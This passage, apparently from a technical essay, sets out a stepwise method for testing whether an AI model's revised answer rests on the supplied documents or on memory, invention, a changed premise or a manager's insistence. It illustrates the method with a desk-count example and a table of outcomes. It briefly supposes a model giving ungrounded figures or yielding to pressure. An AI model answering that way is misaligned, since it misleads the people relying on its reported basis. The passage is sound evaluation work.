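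1. Save the question, documents, tool results and stated assumptions. Ask for a revision in neutral words that add no information.
2. List every claim that differs between the two answers, including intermediate figures.
3. Trace each one to a passage, a stated assumption or a calculation from other traced claims. Anything left over comes from memory, invention or a changed premise.
4. Remove the source of each traced claim, put irrelevant text of similar length in its place, and repeat the revision many times from the same first answer, with the old figure also removed from that answer.
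5. Put the source back with a different value, and repeat.

Step 3 resembles RARR's scoring of edits for attribution, but a source can support a claim that doesn't depend on it. For example, the report supports a total of 188 even if the model derived that total from a remembered 241. Steps 4 and 5 test for dependence, and they could have several outcomes in the desk example.

| Report gives 240 | Headcount removed | Report gives 260 | Likely basis |
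|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | The model asks for the headcount | 201 | The report |
| 194 | 194 | 194 | A remembered 250 |
| 188 | 188 | 188 | A remembered 241, or a memorised answer |
| 188 | 194 | 201 | The report if available, otherwise a remembered 250 |

The last row shows why removal alone isn't enough, since the model falls back on its memory only when the report's headcount is missing. Removal can also cause the opposite error. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Sitao Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded learned answers in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained an unrelated passage. Irrelevant filler might therefore suppress a remembered figure and make the claim appear to have depended on the document.

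The new value has to appear everywhere the old one did. If the report gives 260 staff on one page but department totals that add up to 240 on the next, it may be reasonable for the model to reject the 260. The passages that Longpre and colleagues altered may have had this flaw.

The same approach works for insistence and for changes of reading. To test whether the manager's message caused the change to 200 desks, an experimenter can replace the message with a neutral request to check the answer and compare how often the total is 200. To test a suspected change of reading, the experimenter can add a sentence stating that the 240 staff don't include the 30 new people. If the answer moves from 164 to 188, the model had been reading the question differently.

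A model that copies a false document will pass this test, because the test measures only whether the answer rests on its stated basis. A model whose answer uses the 260 but also mentions a different figure from memory should pass too. The main drawback is the number of revisions required. Testing five claims, each with one removal and one altered value, and repeating each change 20 times would take 200 revisions. That is reasonable for evaluating a system before people rely on it, but too much for every answer. For a single important answer, changing only the figure that matters most and running the revision a few times would catch many replacements with far fewer revisions.
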